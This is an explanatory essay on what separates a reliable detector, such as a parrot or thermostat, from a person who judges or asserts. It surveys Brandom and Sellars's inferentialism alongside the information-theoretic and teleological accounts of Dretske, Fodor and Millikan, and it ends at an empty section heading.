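# Reliable response and inferential commitment: what makes a response a judgment or an assertion

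## What separates a reporter from a reliable detector

To judge is to take something to be the case, in a way that can be correct or incorrect and can serve as a reason. Someone who looks at a tomato and takes it to be ripe has made a judgment. To assert is to publicly put a claim forward as true, as when the same person says "It's ripe" to a friend. People make many judgments in direct response to what is in front of them, without any reasoning. In that respect they resemble smoke alarms and many other things that make no judgments.

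Philosophers disagree about what a response needs to count as a judgment. Some cite its function or the history that produced it. Others, including the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, hold that a response is a judgment only if it has a place in inference.

### Iron, thermostat, parrot, person

In *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, Brandom works through a series of cases while explaining Sellars's 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". A chunk of iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into two kinds. A thermostat also sorts, but it is built to do so; Brandom describes one in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that turns the furnace on when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. The next case is a parrot trained to make the noise "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The last is a person with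 ordinary eyesight who looks at the same things and says "That's red".

The parrot has the words, or at least the sounds, yet something still seems to be missing. The iron and the thermostat cannot show this, because rust and a running furnace look nothing like speech, so one might suspect that they lack only words. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has introduced his conception of mind and language with this comparison several times.

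Brandom's name for what all four have in common is a reliable differential responsive disposition, or RDRD. This is a stable tendency to give one kind of response to one kind of stimulus and not to others. Two rates make the idea precise: how often the response comes when the stimulus is present, and how often it comes when the stimulus is absent. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the parrot makes its noise at 98 of every 100 red things it sees in daylight, and at 3 of every 100 things of other colours:

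P(noise | red) = 0.98

P(noise | not red) = 0.03

The parrot has an RDRD for red because it says "That's red" at a high rate for red things and at a low rate for other things. Both rates are necessary. A parrot that said "That's red" in response to everything would score 100 out of 100 on red things without responding to red. The tendency must also be stable enough to hold for red things the parrot hasn't yet seen, since a run of correct responses could be luck.

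Brandom explains "reliable" a little differently, as usually turning out to be right. That is a third quantity, and it depends on the surroundings as well as on the bird. In a room of 1,000 objects, half of them red, the parrot will make its noise about 505 times, and about 490 of those will be at red things, so it is right 97 per cent of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects are red, it will make the noise at about 10 red things and about 30 others, so it is right one time in four. The two rates are the same in both rooms because they describe the parrot's disposition and not the mix of objects, though they too hold only for a range of conditions, such as daylight.

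The responses in RDRDs must also be described, at least in the basic case, in a naturalistic vocabulary of noises, movements and physical changes. In a footnote, Brandom rules out descriptions such as "correctly using the word 'red'" or "applying the concept *red*". Such richer descriptions would settle the argument in advance. If the person's response is described as "reporting that something is red", the parrot does not share it, but only because the description already assumes the difference between them.

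The person's response can sound exactly like the parrot's. If the person also scores 98 and 3, a record of which objects were present and which noises followed will not tell the two apart. Greater accuracy would not show that a response was a judgment either. A photocell that scored 100 and 0 would be more accurate than both, but nobody would conclude that it was the only one of the three to judge that anything was red.

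Usefulness to a listener does not separate a reporter from a reliable detector either. Someone in the half-red room who hears the noise from behind a screen can raise their confidence that the object is red from 50 to 97 per cent, and the calculation is the same whether a parrot or a person made the noise. Brandom grants that the parrot's noise may mean something to us, who can draw conclusions from it as we do from a measuring instrument, but he denies that it means anything to the parrot.

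### Four questions about the parrot

"Is the parrot really reporting anything?" runs together at least four questions, and people who disagree about the bird may be answering different ones.

- **Content.** Does the noise mean that something is red, or does it merely occur when something is?
- **Assertoric force.** Does the parrot, in making the noise, put anything forward as true?
- **Knowledge.** Does the noise express something that the parrot knows?
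- **Feeling.** Is there any experience that goes with it?

An actor who points at a prop and says "That's red" utters a meaningful sentence but asserts nothing. Someone who mistakes an orange scarf for a red one and calls it red makes an assertion, but doesn't know that the scarf is red, because it isn't. A parrot is awake and presumably sees the red thing, while nobody supposes that a thermostat feels the cold. Brandom calls being awake and feeling *sentience*, and reserves *sapience* for understanding, the ability to use concepts. He reads Sellars as treating the thermostat and the parrot alike because the difference between them is not essential to knowledge. On this view, parrots may feel, and feeling may matter for other purposes, but it is not what turns a response into a report.

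The two views disagree about content and force. Knowledge enters the dispute mainly through people such as the chicken-sexers of the philosophical literature, who sort chicks reliably but cannot say how. Assertoric force depends on content, because nobody can assert without asserting something. So if the parrot's noise has no content, it has no assertoric force either. But a noise might have content and still not be an assertion.

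### Content and force, judgment and assertion

Content is what someone judges or says, and force is what they do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* compares "There is beer in the fridge", which a speaker would typically use to make an assertion, with "Is there a beer in the fridge?", which a speaker would typically use to ask a question. The two sentences have roughly the same content but differ in force.

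The German logician Gottlob Frege made this point with conditionals. A speaker who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" asserts the whole sentence but does not assert that it is raining. Yet "it is raining" must have the same content inside the conditional as it has alone. Otherwise the speaker could not look out of the window, add "It is raining", and conclude that there will be umbrella salesmen. So content cannot simply be a by-product of asserting. The parrot, as described, has only one use for its noise, so nothing in its behaviour shows a content that it could assert on one occasion and merely suppose on another.

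A person can also be disposed to make a claim without endorsing it. Brandom retells Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop and has learnt to call ties green or blue in daylight, usually correctly. After the shop installs electric lights, John finds that ties he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue outside. Under the lights he still feels inclined to say "It's green", but he learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, John's old disposition is still at work in "It looks green", but he no longer endorses the claim that the tie is green. That reading of "looks" is open to dispute, since one might think that John is reporting something about his experience, but the point here is only that being disposed to say something is different from endorsing it. If that is right for John, the parrot's disposition to say "That's red" does not by itself show that the parrot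 endorses anything.

For Frege, we first entertain a thought and then judge by acknowledging it as true. Assertion is the outward sign of that inner step. Michael Dummett, the leading interpreter of Frege, reversed this order, treating judgment as internalized assertion. Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons*, gives neither priority, holding that believing and asserting can be understood only together. The order matters for creatures that do not talk, which might judge without asserting on Frege's account but have no assertions to internalize on Dummett's.

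The phrase "puts forward as true" does not fully explain force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true, in some sense. So does an obsolete label on a bottle, which still presents the contents as gin after someone has refilled the bottle with water. Perhaps the parrot's noise presents something as red in the same way. An assertion needs something more, and accounts of assertion differ over what that is.

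### Concepts and material inference

A concept is what one applies in classifying something. The person who counts the tomato as red applies the concept *red*. Iron and thermostats also classify things in a thin sense, so applying a concept has to mean classifying something under a concept that one grasps. We then need to explain what grasping a concept is. One can say that the reporter, unlike the parrot, is aware of the red thing as red, or understands the word. Brandom calls the appeal to awareness easy but uninformative, and he is right about that much, because it renames the difference between the parrot and the person without explaining it.

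His own explanation relies on Sellars's idea of material inference, an inference that is good because of the non-logical concepts in it. For example, the inference from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" to "Princeton is to the ..." is good because of the content of *west* and *east*. If "west" is replaced with "north" and nothing else changes, the inference is no longer good. A formally valid inference, by contrast, stays valid under any consistent replacement of its non-logical words. "Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal" remains valid whatever terms replace "Socrates", "man" and "mortal".

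Not everyone accepts that there are material inferences. On the traditional view, "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" leaves out the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet", and the inference is valid by its form alone once that premise is restored. Sellars called this view a dogma. Brandom asks what we gain by crediting people with an unspoken grasp of logic when all they show is an ability to tell good inferences from bad ones. His challenge is fair, but it doesn't refute the traditional view, because a defender can always supply a missing premise. The dispute matters little to the parrot's case, because the parrot doesn't infer "That's coloured" from "That's red", with or without a hidden premise.

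### Why the unit is a whole judgment

The parrot says "That's red" and not just "red", and the difference matters because Kant and Frege both held that the basic unit of thought is what a whole sentence expresses. The logic Kant inherited started with concepts, built judgments from them, and built syllogisms from judgments. Logicians before him tended to define a judgment as the representation of a relation between two concepts, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* explains, that definition does not distinguish a judgment from a mere list. The list "tomato, red" is neither right nor wrong. Kant made judgment basic, as the act that unites several representations, and treated concepts as what one uses in judging. Brandom (2014), in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, traces this to the thought that the smallest thing a thinker can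 be responsible for is a judgment, not a single idea. Frege's reason had to do with force, since one can assert, deny or suppose that the tomato is red but cannot assert *red* on its own.

The number of words in a response doesn't determine whether it is a judgment. Someone who answers "Red" when asked the colour of a tomato has made a complete judgment, but a parrot could learn to make a much longer noise than "That's red" without judging anything.

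A theory can start from the whole judgment without explaining its content by inference, though Brandom's account of the history can suggest otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant puts a judgment's propositional content before both its inferential role and its component concepts in the order of explanation. Brandom acknowledges that some theories of meaning start from whole sentences and explain their content by what they represent, for instance by assigning each sentence a set of possible worlds.

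### Necessary, and perhaps sufficient

Almost no one disputes that RDRDs are *necessary* for empirical judgment. Brandom calls a version of this claim, stated for empirical knowledge, the trivial thesis of empiricism, and says that surely no rationalist or idealist has ever denied it. The claim is that a creature with no reliable responses to its surroundings could make no judgments about them, because nothing would connect its words or thoughts to the things they were supposed to be about. It does not imply that every empirical judgment is itself a reliable response. A detective who judges that the butler left by the window was not responding to a butler leaving, and John's early judgments under the electric lights were often wrong.

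The disputed claim is that RDRDs are *sufficient* for judgment. Hardly anyone would defend it without qualification, since iron has an RDRD for damp, and the claim would imply that a rusting gate judges the weather. The version worth testing adds that the response must have the right function or the right history. Brandom names Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan among the theorists who, unlike him, emphasize what concept users share with other creatures and devices. He admits that starting from the similarities risks making too little of the differences, and that his own approach, which starts from the differences, may not do justice to the similarities.

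The added condition excludes the iron, because nothing designed, trained or selected it to rust in the damp. The parrot is harder to exclude, because a trainer rewarded it for making that noise when red things were there. Its response therefore has a history, and arguably a function, of the kind the condition requires.

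## The case that reliable response, with the right function or history, is enough

A thermostat, like the trained parrot, responds as it does because somebody wanted it to. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that people may properly ascribe beliefs to such a device. He made the claim "partly as a provocation", but worked it out in detail.

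### Two thermostats

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three beliefs to it, one for each state: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs.

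An engineer can explain a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, so ascribing beliefs to it needs a reason. McCarthy's reason is that such ascriptions can express what someone knows about a machine and help them predict its behavior or repair it. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken, and the problem turned out to be a stuck valve. But both possibilities were sensible to check, and would have been equally sensible if the thermostats had had quite different parts inside.

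McCarthy judges ascribed beliefs as a set. A good set includes the obvious consequences of some of its members, is mostly consistent, changes sensibly with what the machine detects, and makes the machine's behaviour look like a way of reaching its goals. It should also contain no more beliefs than the behaviour calls for, which is why he ascribes none to stones. He treats the thermostat's three beliefs as independent of one another, so it meets these conditions without reasoning. He also sees no need to credit it with understanding the concept *too cold*, since the words belong to our language and not to the thermostat. His claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, because he ascribes beliefs to the thermostat without crediting it with applying concepts, which judgment requires.

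In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the "intentional stance" is a believer. To take this stance is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett distinguishes this from predicting what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. A lectern isn't a believer, because ascribing to it a desire to stay where it is lets us predict only what we already knew.

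Dennett at first grants, for the sake of argument, that a thermostat has beliefs about the room and the boiler, then withdraws most of them. The same mechanism, attached to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing inside it ties it to any one of these jobs. The most it can believe is that the A is too F, where what "A" and "F" stand for depends entirely on what the mechanism is attached to.

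Dennett then gives the device an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device's inner workings fit fewer subject matters, and it becomes harder to use the device on a water tank. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though he finds "no magic moment" in the transition.

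The enriched thermostat has more links to the world, but its states also play a larger role as conclusions and premises. Dennett's account of how a thermostat could become a believer therefore depends partly on inference, which he treats as one kind of complexity among others.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test for belief, which is whether talk of beliefs and desires unifies a range of behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. One mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing. But an animal may seek food in many ways, prompted by many kinds of sensory input. No one chemical explanation covers just those episodes, while "it wanted food and did what it thought would provide some" does. By this test, many animals have beliefs and the thermostat does not. That seems a better place to draw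 the line than McCarthy's, and it still doesn't require language.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle took McCarthy's claim literally and rejected it. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He added that if the thermostat has beliefs, so do the telephone and the light switch, and the theory no longer distinguishes minds from everything else. The objection formed part of his Chinese room argument, in which a man follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and gives the right answers without understanding Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies Searle's wider target as the view that causal roles define mental states.

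McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, has a good answer to the charge that beliefs would be everywhere. He ascribed beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it. It can be useful to tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, but ascribing beliefs to a light switch has no similar use. He compared thermostats to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if no set had more than one member.

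Searle's starting point is harder to answer, because the usefulness of describing something as having beliefs or wants doesn't show that it has them. Dennett recalls an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking another. That reasoning worked too, but it doesn't show that lightning wants anything. Dennett replies that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He is right, and this refutes the idea that whether something has beliefs depends only on the observer. It doesn't settle whether the thermostat's state means anything apart from how people use it. To settle that, someone would have to show how a state can have a meaning that its interpreters didn't give it.

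### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske took on that task, though he shared some of Searle's doubts about machines. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) held that symbols count as information in the true sense only if they have some relevance for the entity manipulating them, and that a computer's numerals have no such relevance. In *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, Richardson (1996) describes Dretske's theory as an attempt to show how a physical thing could have meaning it does not derive from anyone else.

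His raw material was the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon had developed to measure how much information a channel can transmit. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside, and Adams, in *Informational Turn in Philosophy*, gives this as one reason why philosophers were slow to see what the theory could do for meaning. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, a summary of his 1981 book, asks what information a particular signal carries as well as how much. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when two conditions hold, where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the source:

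P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1

P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

The second condition ensures that the signal adds something. Suppose a set of keys is equally likely to be in any of three drawers, and Ann has already found the first drawer empty. For her, the probability that the keys are in the third drawer is 1/2. If she then finds the second drawer empty, the probability rises to 1, so the empty second drawer carries the information that the keys are in the third. Ben has not looked in the first drawer. If he finds the second drawer empty, the probability for him rises only from 1/3 to 1/2, so the empty drawer does not carry that information for him.

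The definition requires a probability of 1. The parrot in the half-red room is right only 97 per cent of the time, so its noise does not carry the information that something is red. A parrot that responded to only half of the red things, but never to anything else, would meet the requirement. The definition allows any number of misses but no false alarms, so the responses that satisfy it are not simply the ones we would ordinarily call reliable.

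In *Probability and information*, Suppes thinks that Dretske is mistaken to require a probability of 1, but that the mistake isn't fatal to the general plan. Dretske required it because he thought that if A carries the information that B is so, and B's being so carries the information that C is so, then A should carry the information that C is so. A lower threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the threshold were 0.95, and a message passed through five people, each with an independent 0.95 chance of repeating it correctly. Each person would meet the threshold, but the chance that all five got it right would be about 0.77. Scarantino later proposed a different definition, based on how a signal changes probabilities. That kind of definition suits the parrot and most living things better, but it doesn't guarantee that A carries the information that C is so.

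A state can carry information without being a belief. Dretske compares two ways of conveying that a cup has coffee in it. The spoken sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys this and nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. A photograph can't convey it without also showing roughly how much coffee there is and the shape of the cup. Dretske calls the first form digital and the second analog. He holds that perception supplies information in analog form, and that a creature applies a concept when it extracts one piece and drops the rest. This is how he distinguishes seeing a duck from recognizing it as a duck. Two people may have the same view of a pond, but only one of them may have a state that registers just that a duck is there.

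Dretske defines knowledge in the same terms. As Jaeger (2004) presents the definition, a person knows that *s* is *F* if they believe it and the information that *s* is *F* causes or sustains the belief. The person need not be able to give a reason.

### Room for error

Information in this sense cannot be false. If a signal carries the information that the button has been pushed, the probability that it has been pushed is 1. Beliefs can be false, so having a belief must involve more than carrying information. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's view that a system's power to get things right is "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong.

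Suppose a doorbell has a fault that sometimes makes it ring when nobody is there. Its ringing then carries, at most, the information that either someone has pushed the button or the fault has closed the circuit. People still take a false ring to mean that someone is at the door, and as Feser (2010) explains, Dretske attributes this to the bell's function, which is to signal when someone pushes the button. He calls this kind of meaning functional meaning. We give the doorbell its function, so Dretske looked for natural functions that arise from an organism's needs.

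One of his examples is a kind of marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. Oxygen is toxic to it, and in the northern hemisphere the magnets direct it down towards water without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet over the bacterium, it swims up and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresented where the safe water was. We could also say that their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. Nothing about the bacterium seems to settle which description is right.

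Dretske's answer was to require learning. In the 1983 summary, the content of a structure is the information that it developed to carry while the creature was learning. Once the structure exists, other things can trigger it, and its content is then false. He also considered creatures that can learn new cues. An animal that recognizes a predator by sight may come to recognize it by smell or by the alarm calls of birds, so over time its inner state corresponds to the predator and not to any fixed list of cues.

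By 1988 his account gave more weight to how learning changes behaviour. Suppose a state in the parrot's brain already occurs when red things are in view, and the trainer gives the bird a seed whenever it makes the right noise in front of one. Over many trials the state comes to control the noise because it indicates red. By giving it this control, learning also gives the state the function of indicating red. If an orange scarf later triggers the state, it misrepresents the scarf as red.

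This is a stronger result than the bare RDRD could provide, and it applies to the parrot after all. But it still doesn't make the bird a reporter, because red is represented by a state in the bird's brain, not by the noise it makes to get a seed.

### Why "cow" does not mean "cow or horse in the dark"

Jerry Fodor used an example about a cow and a horse to question whether learning really leaves room for error. A woman has an inner state, or mental word, that cows trigger. On a dark night a horse triggers it too, and she takes the horse for a cow. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that of 1,000 occurrences of the state, cows cause 950 and horses in the dark cause 50. Given the state, the probability that a cow is there is 0.95, and the probability that either a cow or a horse in the dark is there is 1. By the information condition, her state means "cow or horse in the dark", and she has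 made no mistake about the horse. The same reasoning would turn every error into a correct application of a wider concept. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

One might reply that the state means whatever causes it in good conditions, such as daylight. This helps only if someone can say which conditions are good without describing them as the ones in which the woman identifies cows correctly, because that description would assume the meaning the theory was supposed to explain.

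Dretske's learning period does not obviously solve the problem either. Perhaps the woman learnt "cow" as a child, from cows in daylight. But if somebody had shown her a horse on a dark night during those lessons, it would have triggered the same state. So even then the state was reliably connected to cows-or-horses-in-the-dark, and it was an accident that only cows turned up. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, concludes that the appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Dretske can answer that the child learnt the response because of the cows that were actually in the field, not the horses that might have been. That is a fair answer, but it relies on what actually happened rather than on what the state reliably indicates.

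Fodor's own solution does not appeal to history. Cows cause the woman's state, and so do horses on dark nights, but horses cause it only because she mistakes them for cows. If cows stopped causing the state, horses would stop too, but if her night vision improved and horses stopped causing it, cows would still do so. The horse connection therefore depends on the cow connection but not the reverse, which Fodor calls asymmetric dependence. He holds that the state means the thing whose connection to it does not depend on the others. Her response to a horse is then an error, whatever she learnt as a child.

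But cows trigger the state through their look. If that look stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, whereas if cows came to look different, a dummy with the old look would still trigger it. So the connection with cows seems to depend asymmetrically on the connection with the look, and by Fodor's rule "cow" would mean "thing with a cowish look". Fodor can reply that there is no single look, and that the woman can also recognize cows by their lowing, their smell or a farmer's word. She could lose any one of these routes and still respond to cows. This reply is plausible for her but helps much less with a parrot that has only one route to red. It also relies on routes that look much like inference, such as taking the farmer's word.

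### Millikan on biological function

Ruth Millikan explains error in terms of a thing's function, which she derives from its causal history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Her paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that a device can have a function it is unable to perform, as a malformed heart does when it cannot pump.

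Representations fit this pattern when one thing produces them and another uses them. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The practice survived because some of those dives saved beavers when danger was present, so the slap means danger. It would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, because diving unnecessarily does little harm compared with missing a predator. On Millikan's account, a signal's meaning depends on which past successes explain why it is still in use, so the account does not require the high rates of correct response that define an RDRD.

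The same reasoning applies to the woman and the horse. Human beings inherited mechanisms for learning to recognize kinds of things, and these mechanisms give functions to the states they produce. If her "cow" state guides people to milk, it succeeds because of cows, not because of horses seen in the dark. L'Hôte (2009) considers this ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories over rivals like Fodor's.

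The standard objection is Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of a living man. The copy walks home and says "There's a cow" when it passes one. It has no evolutionary history and has learnt nothing, so on Millikan's account its states have no functions and no content. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, critics find this incredible and reject any theory that implies it, including Dretske's. Millikan can reply that her theory is about what functions are in the actual world, not what people would say about imaginary cases, just as a liquid could look like water without being water. This reply protects the theory, but it rules out the natural explanation of how the copy identifies cows so well. Fodor's account avoids the problem because it bases content only on present dependence relations.

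Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University took it as accepted wisdom that nobody had ever properly solved it. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress. Both views could be right, since each theory identifies some errors as errors.

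### What the additions are, and what they are not

Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all deny that a bare RDRD is a belief. Dretske also requires that learning has given the inner state the function of indicating something, and that the state controls behaviour because of what it indicates. Millikan requires a history in which the state helped those who used it by corresponding to how things were. Fodor adds asymmetric dependence, which gives a mental word its content. But having the word "cow" in mind is not yet believing that a cow is present, since the same word might occur in a wish or a supposition. For a belief, Fodor requires a whole mental sentence that plays the causal role of a belief in the person's reasoning and action. He therefore distinguishes content from force, at least for mental states.

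None of these additions is a norm of inference between speakers. A heart is supposed to pump, but a heart that fails has not violated a commitment, and nobody is entitled to ask it for a justification. Similarly, a state that is supposed to indicate cows can fail to do so without its owner having undertaken any commitment. Asymmetric dependence is even further from a norm, since it is a fact about which causal connections would survive the loss of others. A solitary animal could meet the conditions of all three accounts. Even the beavers, which do respond to one another, need no practice of challenging or withdrawing a slap.

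McCarthy and Dennett come closer, because both use standards of rationality. McCarthy wants a set of beliefs to include its obvious consequences, and Dennett starts by ascribing the beliefs that a system ought to have. But these are standards for choosing a good description. If a device fails to draw a consequence, the observer ascribes less to it, but the failure doesn't break a commitment to anyone. The rule-following problem is a further dispute about whether facts about dispositions or functions could ever amount to following a rule.

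Defenders of these theories can accept all of this. They set out to explain how a state can be about something and be wrong about it, and they may hold that obligations between speakers came later and depend on such states. On that view, people could hold one another to their claims only because they already had beliefs to express.

### What the view buys

An account that starts from reliable response can treat human thought as continuous with animal thought. A hungry animal that can find food by sight, smell and memory has states that guide it, sometimes mislead it, and can improve as it learns. Dretske and Millikan can say what those states represent without assuming that the animal has a language or takes part in a practice of giving reasons. They can also describe an infant in the same terms before and after it learns to talk. An account that reserves content for speakers has to explain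 why the infant's first words do not simply express something the infant could already think.

The view also explains meaning in terms that the natural sciences already use. Scientists can use the notions of probability, causal law, learning and natural selection without first appealing to meaning or correctness. If any of these theories succeeds, content is no more mysterious than the function of a kidney. The disjunction problem gives serious reason to doubt that one will. But a theory that begins with what speakers ought to infer relies on norms, which its defenders must either explain or take as basic.

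Perhaps the most important advantage of this view is that it helps explain how thoughts can be about particular things. Dennett says that a simple thermostat's state concerns one particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to it, and he says the same of people. A man's belief that the boiler is on is about the one in his own cellar, even if an exact duplicate exists on a distant planet, because he has dealings only with his own. Connections among a system's own states could not determine which boiler the belief is about, since they would be the same in both places. Similarly, a thermostat can fit a room, a water tank and a train equally well, so its inner organization can leave open what its state is about. Causal links to the surroundings help to settle this.

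## The case that a response needs a place in inference

Philosophers who explain judgment by inference agree that words and thoughts need causal links to the surroundings. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars grants that "red" would not be the word it is unless people tended to respond to red objects, in standard conditions, with something that has the force of "This is red". He also grants that it would not be a predicate without a predicate's grammar, which lets speakers attach it to a subject or negate it. But he denies that this grammar and the tendency to respond are together enough for "red" to mean red.

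### The thermometer view

Sellars calls the view that reliable responses are enough for judgment or assertion the "thermometer view", a label he takes from the British philosopher H. H. Price, who used it as a criticism. An engineer could fit a thermometer with a speaker so that it announced "It is 20 degrees in here. It is not 25 degrees" whenever the room was at 20 degrees. Its sentences would be grammatical and its responses reliable, but it would no more mean anything by them than an ordinary thermometer does by the height of its mercury.

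Sellars thinks the view would have little appeal without a mistake about the word "means". The sentence "In German, 'rot' means red" looks like "Cowley adjoins Oxford", which states a relation between two places. So people suppose that "rot" must be related to the quality red, and association is the obvious candidate. But "means" has the same sense in "'Und' means and", and nobody thinks an object called Conjunction makes Germans say "und". On his account, we use both sentences about German to tell an English speaker that a German word has the same role as a familiar English one. "Und" is a connective, and "rot" is a word for reporting what one sees.

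So someone can know that "rot" means red without knowing anything about what that job involves. Sellars believes the job is complicated, and that nobody understands "red" without a good deal of other knowledge, but so far he has shown only that the grammar of "means" allows this. A follower of Dretske or Fodor could accept everything Sellars says about "und" and "rot" and still hold that the right kind of causal connection enables "rot" to do its job.

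One might try to improve on the thermometer by adding awareness. People often picture a child who is learning to talk as already dimly aware of colours and objects, rather like an adult in a strange forest at night, and as needing only labels for them. Sellars replies that being aware of something as red is already classifying it, which is what the theory has to explain. He sharpens the difficulty with three claims about sensation that he finds in classical empiricism:

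A. Sensing a red patch entails knowing, without inference, that it is red.

B. The ability to sense red patches is unlearned.

C. The ability to know that something is thus-and-so is learned.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Sellars drops A, which allows a baby to have sensations of red without knowing that anything is red. The parrot may have such sensations too, and if so, they can't be what it lacks. The argument is weakest at C. Sellars keeps C because dropping it would go against the empiricist tradition, but that won't trouble anyone who thinks infants are born with some concepts.

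### The two-ply account of observation

Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, reconstructs Sellars's view from several arguments in Sellars's essay, and admits that Sellars does not make it as explicit as one would like. On this view, someone who reports what they see exercises two abilities at once. One is a reliable differential responsive disposition (RDRD), which they may share with a parrot. The other is the ability to take up a position in what Sellars calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. When a person says "That's red", they make a move in this game because they can offer the claim as a reason for other claims, and other people can ask them for a reason for it.

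Taking up a position involves both force and content, which Brandom thinks Sellars did not carefully distinguish. The force is the speaker's endorsement, and a full account of it needs the notions of commitment and entitlement. The content is what the speaker endorses, and it has a place among reasons. That place is the claim's inferential role, that is, what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. *Inferentialism* is the view that conceptual content consists in, or is explained by, inferential role.

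The tie shop example gives the account some support, since John, in saying "It looks green," is disposed to call the tie green but doesn't endorse the claim that it is. Brandom uses this to explain why a person can wonder whether a tie that looks green really is green, but can't sensibly wonder whether it only looks to look green. Descartes concluded that we can't be mistaken about appearances. On the two-ply account, John can't be mistaken because he hasn't made a claim that could turn out wrong. This explanation is simple, though Brandom concedes that Sellars's story shows how talk of looks could develop from talk of colours, not that it had to.

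### The argument in steps

In the first chapter of *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom argues from this account that the parrot has no concepts. Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, the third chapter, argues in the same way that it has no beliefs. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A parrot and a person can have the same RDRD for red things.
2. The person who says "That's red" judges that something is red, and the parrot does not.
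3. So an RDRD is not enough for judgment (from 1 and 2).
4. To judge that something is red is to apply the concept *red* to it.
5. A response applies a concept only if it can serve, for the one who makes it, as a premise and as a conclusion in inferences.
6. The parrot's noise cannot serve, for the parrot, as either.
7. So the parrot's noise is not a judgment, and neither is any other response without a place in inference (from 4, 5 and 6).

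The argument depends mainly on premise 5, since premises 1 and 6 are true of the parrot as Brandom describes it and premise 4 is close to a definition. Premise 5 needs the words "for the one who makes it" because a listener can use the parrot's noise as a premise whether or not the parrot can.

Brandom supports premise 5 partly by appealing to the contrast in premise 2. He asks what difference between the parrot and the person explains why only the person judges, and answers that it is the response's role in inference. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it treats the parrot's lack of judgment as evidence, so it can't convince someone who thinks the parrot does judge. Few people need convincing about the parrot, but this limitation matters when people disagree about whether a creature judges, because there is then no agreed verdict to start from.

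The third chapter offers more direct support. We state what someone believes with a that-clause, as in "she believes that it is red", and anything we can state in this way can be a premise or a conclusion. Brandom claims that states with no inferential relations to one another are not recognizable as beliefs. A man might say "That's red" whenever he is shown something red, but at the same time deny that it has any colour, call it green all over, and treat nothing anyone tells him as relevant. At some point we would stop saying that he believed it was red.

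The example supports premise 5 as a requirement on judgment. Inferentialism is stronger because it is a claim about where a judgment's content comes from. Fodor could accept the requirement, since he holds that a belief is a mental sentence that plays a certain part in a person's reasoning. He rejects inferentialism because he thinks the words in that sentence already have their content. In *Brandom Beleaguered* (2007), Fodor and the philosopher of language Ernest Lepore hold that "tree" could mean what it does even if there were no sentences, and that there could be minds able to think *of* things but unable to think *that* anything is so. The conclusion about the parrot needs only the requirement, so one can accept that conclusion and still agree with Fodor about content.

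### What the parrot does not do with its colours

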